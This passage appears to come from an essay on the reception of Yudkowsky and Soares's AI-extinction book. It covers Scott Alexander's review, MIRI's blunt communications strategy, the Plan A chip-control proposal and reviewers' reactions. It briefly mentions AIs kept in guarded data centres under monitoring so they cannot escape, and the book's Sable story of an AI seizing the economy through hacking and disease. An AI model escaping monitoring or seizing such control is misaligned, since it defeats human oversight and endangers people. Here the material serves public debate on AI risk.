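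Alexander has since written at length about the drawbacks of another proposal, Plan A, which he defends. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and he wrote part of it. In *Introducing Plan A* he explains that the United States and China would track down an estimated 98.5 percent of AI chips and put them in data centres that each country could inspect. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* he answers people who see this as the start of a global panopticon. He compares it with US regulation of Xanax, whose makers and sellers have to register and accept inspections while most other people notice nothing. He accepts that the plan has real drawbacks, including a ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and possibly a later tax on ordinary computers.

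That defence covers only part of what the book proposes. Plan A would require companies to publish the research behind their models, so that no single company or country could get far ahead of the others. The book would make publishing such research a crime. Plan A would also let AI keep advancing, under a ceiling that both countries raise together, until it reaches the level of the greatest human geniuses in the mid-2030s. The two countries would then hold it there for about ten years.

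Alexander also has reasons for not waiting much longer than that. Treaties break down. The New START agreement on nuclear arms expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted a much shorter time. The hidden 1.5 percent of chips might be enough to produce a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. Ordinary hardware will keep improving until a university could train one. Meanwhile, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help reduce would continue to threaten people. He thinks all this limits a delay to decades at most. These problems would also affect MIRI's agreement, which has no end date.

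The plans differ most in how they would use the time. Under Plan A, huge numbers of genius-level AIs would work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where people and other AIs would watch them. Alexander assumes these AIs would be too weak to escape, but not that they would be trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares reject using AI to solve alignment, because they think an AI clever enough to do so would already be dangerous.

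## Was this a good way to warn the general public?

A treaty like MIRI's requires willing governments. MIRI admits that the political will is missing, and the book was part of an attempt to create it. In 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy aimed at persuading the major powers to shut down development of the most capable AI systems ("frontier AI") worldwide. MIRI was considering projects that included a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out.

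### The case for bluntness

Politicians make laws by trading concessions, and MIRI fears that this process would turn a law meant to keep humanity alive into a useless compromise. It expects strong enough laws only from politicians who themselves believe that misaligned AI smarter than humans will kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI therefore wants above all to reach policymakers, their staff and the advisers they trust, especially those with experience in national security. It also wants to reach the public, because elected politicians try to please voters. It doesn't expect to convince most officially recognised AI experts, and doesn't think it needs to.

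Several people advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, stay inside the Overton window (the range of opinions considered respectable in politics), and not waste MIRI's credibility on being weird. MIRI declined. It replied that many organisations already work that way, and that many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but say something weaker in public. It also thinks that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that a softened message will never get governments to do anything as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. It accepts that it may lose some invitations in the short term by being blunt.

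Governments sometimes act on only part of a warning. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, partly because the public feared fallout, which was not the worst danger of nuclear weapons. But the treaty let all three keep testing underground and building bombs, which is the sort of result MIRI fears.

MIRI also makes the more modest request that governments and AI laboratories prepare an "off-switch", meaning the controls they would need to halt dangerous development if they later decided to. An incrementalist could support that without believing the rest of MIRI's case.

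In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast version of his review, Alexander describes the dispute with some mockery of both sides. Incrementalists think a cautious approach keeps them on good terms with universities, industry and government, which prefer to deal with "normal clean-shaven interlocutors". MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious, focus-grouped language and might rise up against AI if someone made the case clearly. He says both sides believe their own messages and don't want to adjust them for publicity, but each also thinks, "coincidentally", that its own message is the better publicity.

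That coincidence should make both sides a little suspicious of themselves, since people easily believe that others need to hear what they already want to say. Both could still be right, because they have different listeners in mind. A civil servant may trust a moderate more, while a voter may remember only the person who said that everyone would die. But neither side can choose who hears its message, and the donor who told MacAskill that AI safety was a dumb idea had apparently heard the blunt version.

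Alexander had seen some evidence that MIRI was right about the public. In April 2023, in a post that Scene Wiki's *Nate Soares* preserves, he wrote that people working on alignment had always assumed their worries sounded too weird for normal people and that politics was hopeless unless some disaster alarmed the public. Then OpenAI released GPT-4, about 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and Alexander began to worry that the public might go too far and ban AI forever. So the public was readier to worry than the specialists had supposed. But by his own account a very good product changed the mood, and he doesn't credit anyone's blunt message.

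Arc magazine's reviewer points out that Yudkowsky and Soares think a safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable, and that they play down their transhumanism, the hope that people will use technology to become more than human, to build a coalition. MIRI similarly uses a footnote in its strategy to say that it would be "tragic" never to build AI smarter than humans. Nobody has to mention all their hopes in every book, so this isn't dishonest, but it is a small example of the coalition-building that MIRI says it leaves to others. Someone who joins the campaign because she hates the idea of superintelligence may be surprised to learn that its leaders eventually want a safe version of it.

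### Alexander on the writing

Alexander calls it "an impressive book" despite his complaints, and would be comfortable recommending it to ordinary people as an introduction. He says Yudkowsky has flashes of genius at his best, but at his worst writes long digressions about how stupid everyone who disagrees with him is. He considers Soares as thoughtful but more measured, and credits him with turning the book into something that "respects its readers' time and intelligence". *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), a hostile review for the New Statesman, also says Soares curtailed Yudkowsky's "logorrhea".

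The review also praises the book's parables, and quotes one at length in the part that Scene Wiki's *Star Wars* reproduces. In this parable, gods play a game in which each sponsors a family of species. Two million years ago, an obscure ape-god announces that the game is nearly won. The other gods can't see how, since the apes have no armour, claws or poison. The redwood-god especially doubts that the apes will ever reach the moon, arguing that no creature can think its way into orbit and that apes don't even produce rocket fuel in their bodies.

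The parable shows a newcomer, without technical terms, how intelligence could look harmless until it is too late to act. It is much weaker as evidence, because readers already know that the apes succeeded, and the story gives them no way to judge how likely AI is to do the same. One commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy had already complained that its arguments relied so heavily on analogy and metaphor that they were hard to answer precisely. The Spectator thought the book's argument urgent but "not well developed". The parables also do little for the reader Alexander worries about, who has heard many warnings of disaster and wants to know why this one is different.

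Alexander thinks the Sable story is so dramatic because Yudkowsky and Soares have worked on AI risk for too long and are still answering objections from 2005. In the story, Sable has to "earn" control of the economy by hacking and spreading disease, whereas he thinks real companies would simply hand it over.

Alexander may be right about the companies, but he isn't a typical reader. He has heard the old objections so often that they bore him, while someone reading their first book about AI may well start by asking why nobody would just switch it off. That reader could need a chapter he finds useless. The drama is harder to defend on these grounds, because newcomers are also the readers most likely to find an AI boyfriend and a cancer virus excessive.

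### The Harry Potter precedent

Alexander has misjudged Yudkowsky's ideas about publicity before. About fifteen years before the review, when Yudkowsky was nearly the only person working full time on AI safety, he decided to help the cause by writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a Harry Potter story about rational thinking. It grew to 660,000 words, according to 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic*. Many people, including Alexander, gently suggested that he might have better things to do.

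Alexander now says that Yudkowsky "proved us wronger than anyone has ever been wrong before". In a passage quoted on Scene Wiki's page for *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, he says that hundreds of thousands of people read the story and that it won over a large share of the world's best science and engineering students. He still meets MIT students who say publicly that their adviser got them into AI safety but admit privately that the fan fiction did. He estimates that, at the salaries AI companies now pay, the story brought Yudkowsky "a few billion dollars in free labor".

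The fan fiction's success gives people who doubted it little reason to distrust their doubts about the new book, because recruiting people to a field is very different from winning votes. Suppose 300,000 people read the fan fiction and one in a hundred went into AI safety. Those 3,000 recruits would have transformed a tiny field, even if the other 297,000 readers thought the story was silly. A campaign for an international ban would fail if it persuaded only one voter in a hundred.

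The story's readers were different too. 404 Media describes it as hugely popular among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and among people already very worried about AI. Some of them may have become worried partly because they read the story. But people who finish a 660,000-word story about rational thinking and wizards are not much like the average voter.

Alexander also hears more about the story's successes than its failures, because he meets the students it brought to AI safety but has little occasion to meet those it put off. He does know that it annoyed some people. He turned down a request for a grant to give copies to students in Bangalore because people had been angry the last time anyone spent charity money on printing fan fiction. An author also can't choose whom a book inspires. According to The Spectator, the story's admirers include Caroline Ellison,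 who ran the trading firm behind the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business.

Even the few billion dollars may be a smaller achievement than it sounds. MIRI has moved its priorities from technical alignment research to policy and communications because it thinks that only a shutdown will prevent disaster. If MIRI is right, humanity needs a shutdown more than it needs many talented young researchers.

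The precedent shows that Alexander can be badly wrong about what readers will like. That is a reason to give less weight both to his complaints about the Sable story and to his confidence that the book suits ordinary people.

### What other readers thought

Reviewers who wanted the book to succeed disagreed about what was wrong with it. Alexander disliked the middle. Shlegeris thought the first two parts were the best available explanation for lay readers of why AI might be misaligned, but he found the last part "pretty bad" and suggested skipping it. Transformer's reviewer thought the book should be a wake-up call and regretted that it was "such a chore to read". Mowshowitz called it the best long explanation of why everyone would die, though he would put "probably" before "dies".

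A reader who follows Shlegeris's advice will learn about the danger but not about the proposed ban. That would suit an incrementalist well, but MIRI wrote the book to get the ban, so frightening the public would achieve only part of its aim.

Collier goes further by insisting that details matter, which means that a book can raise the alarm and still be a bad thing. *IABIED and Memetic Engineering* takes the opposite view of what books are for. It answers complaints that the book's title is sensational by quoting an old anecdote of Alexander's, in which an academic told him that a book isn't for communicating ideas at all. It is "a ritual object used to power a media blitz" that fixes about a paragraph in the public mind.

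If the academic is right, hardly anyone will notice the details Collier cares about, and the title will have most of the effect. But the title leaves out the condition about present techniques, so the public will probably hear a cruder claim than the one Yudkowsky and Soares defend. The details will also matter once someone has to write a law, because whether a government should limit people to eight chips or eight thousand depends on the sort of question that a media blitz leaves out.

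Some reviewers were wholly or partly outside the field. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by the writer with the national security background, is a clear case of Alexander's recommendation working, though that writer already read his blog. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* is by someone who wanted a simple statement of Yudkowsky's case without reading the million or so words of his earlier essays, and who "mostly got it". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, a blogger called cipher reports having many qualms by page 49 and then changing sides. By contrast, *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is by a reader who had been excited about the book and hoped to learn in detail how modern AI works and why present safety methods are likely to fail, but the book didn't provide that.

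All these people were interested enough to seek out the book and write about it online. Newspaper critics are in some ways a better test, since an editor may assign them a book they would never have chosen. Reactions varied widely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, notes that the physicist Max Tegmark called the book "the most important book of the decade" while the New York Times likened it to Scientology. Marcus thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

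In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For October 2025* (2025), Alexander said that every review he had seen, positive or negative, contained something useful, except the one in the New York Times. He blamed that one on a literary world in which people spend years fighting for the top reviewing jobs and then don't bother to read the books. The critic did miss a definition, but the comparison with Scientology is still useful evidence of how the book can strike an intelligent person who doesn't already take the subject seriously, and MIRI needs to persuade many such people.

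Some of the book's supporters wanted friendly critics to complain less in public. In the discussion around *This is a review of the reviews*, one of them said the most useful people now are scouts, who try to see the situation accurately, but who will sometimes act like soldiers. A critic replied that they had recommended the book to acquaintances and would leave out the nitpicking on any public platform. This may be sensible campaigning, but it is uncomfortably close to saying one thing in private and another in public, which MIRI accuses other organisations of doing. Alexander followed MIRI's advice better than some of its allies did by putting his recommendation and his doubts in the same post.

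### Did it change anyone's mind?

*IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reports that the book reached seventh place on the New York Times's combined list of print and electronic nonfiction, and eighth among hardcovers. One commenter there was puzzled because the book had few reviews on Amazon, and asked what the list measured. A rank depends on what else is selling that week and doesn't show total sales. The ranks also reflect organised effort, since MIRI's supporters had worked hard to get the book onto the list and Alexander had encouraged his readers to order early. Another commenter thought that a place on the list leads bookshops to stock more copies, which would be a benefit regardless of who bought the first ones.

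The book got the attention of some of the people MIRI most wanted to reach. In July 2025, Alexander was surprised by its endorsements, which included ones from Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and a former undersecretary of Homeland Security. Soares explained the argument on a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, in Bateman and Soares (2025), *Will AI Kill Us All?*. Lawfare, which covers national security law, published a review by Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. As Kraus's title shows, this attention didn't necessarily mean agreement, and the semi-outsider with the security background came away thinking that the treaty wouldn't work.

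Many more people may have heard the argument second-hand. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made its third AI video about the book's claim after deciding that its first two had not addressed the big idea directly. On the day the book came out, MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) offered discussion questions and help for reading groups, possibly including free copies.

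MIRI had no good way of telling how much any of this achieved. It admitted in its 2024 strategy that the effects of its articles, podcasts and interviews were hard to measure, so it was trying many things at once. One participant in a later online discussion tentatively thought the book had done less than *AI 2027* to change how the public sees AI risk, but admitted to being angry with Yudkowsky at the time. The two would be hard to compare even with good figures, since *AI 2027* is free online and came out five months earlier.

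Opinion polls can't settle the question either. If a poll found that most Americans were worried about AI in 2026, we still wouldn't know whether they were less worried before September 2025, and any increase could have come from another year of using AI and reading news about it. The book's readership is also probably far too small for a direct effect to show. If 300,000 of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States read the book and all of them became worried for the first time, the national figure would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point, while a typical poll has a margin of error of around three points. The book could have had a much larger effect through the press, videos and politicians, but a poll can't separate that from the effect of everything else people heard from those sources. Concern about survival also doesn't imply support for a ban, since Alexander is concerned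 but proposes something else.

Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment. They could randomly assign people to read a chapter of the book, a moderate case for caution, or something unrelated, then ask them some weeks later what they believed and which policies they would support. The results wouldn't predict what a senator would do, but they would test on ordinary readers the assumptions MIRI and the incrementalists each make about their own message.
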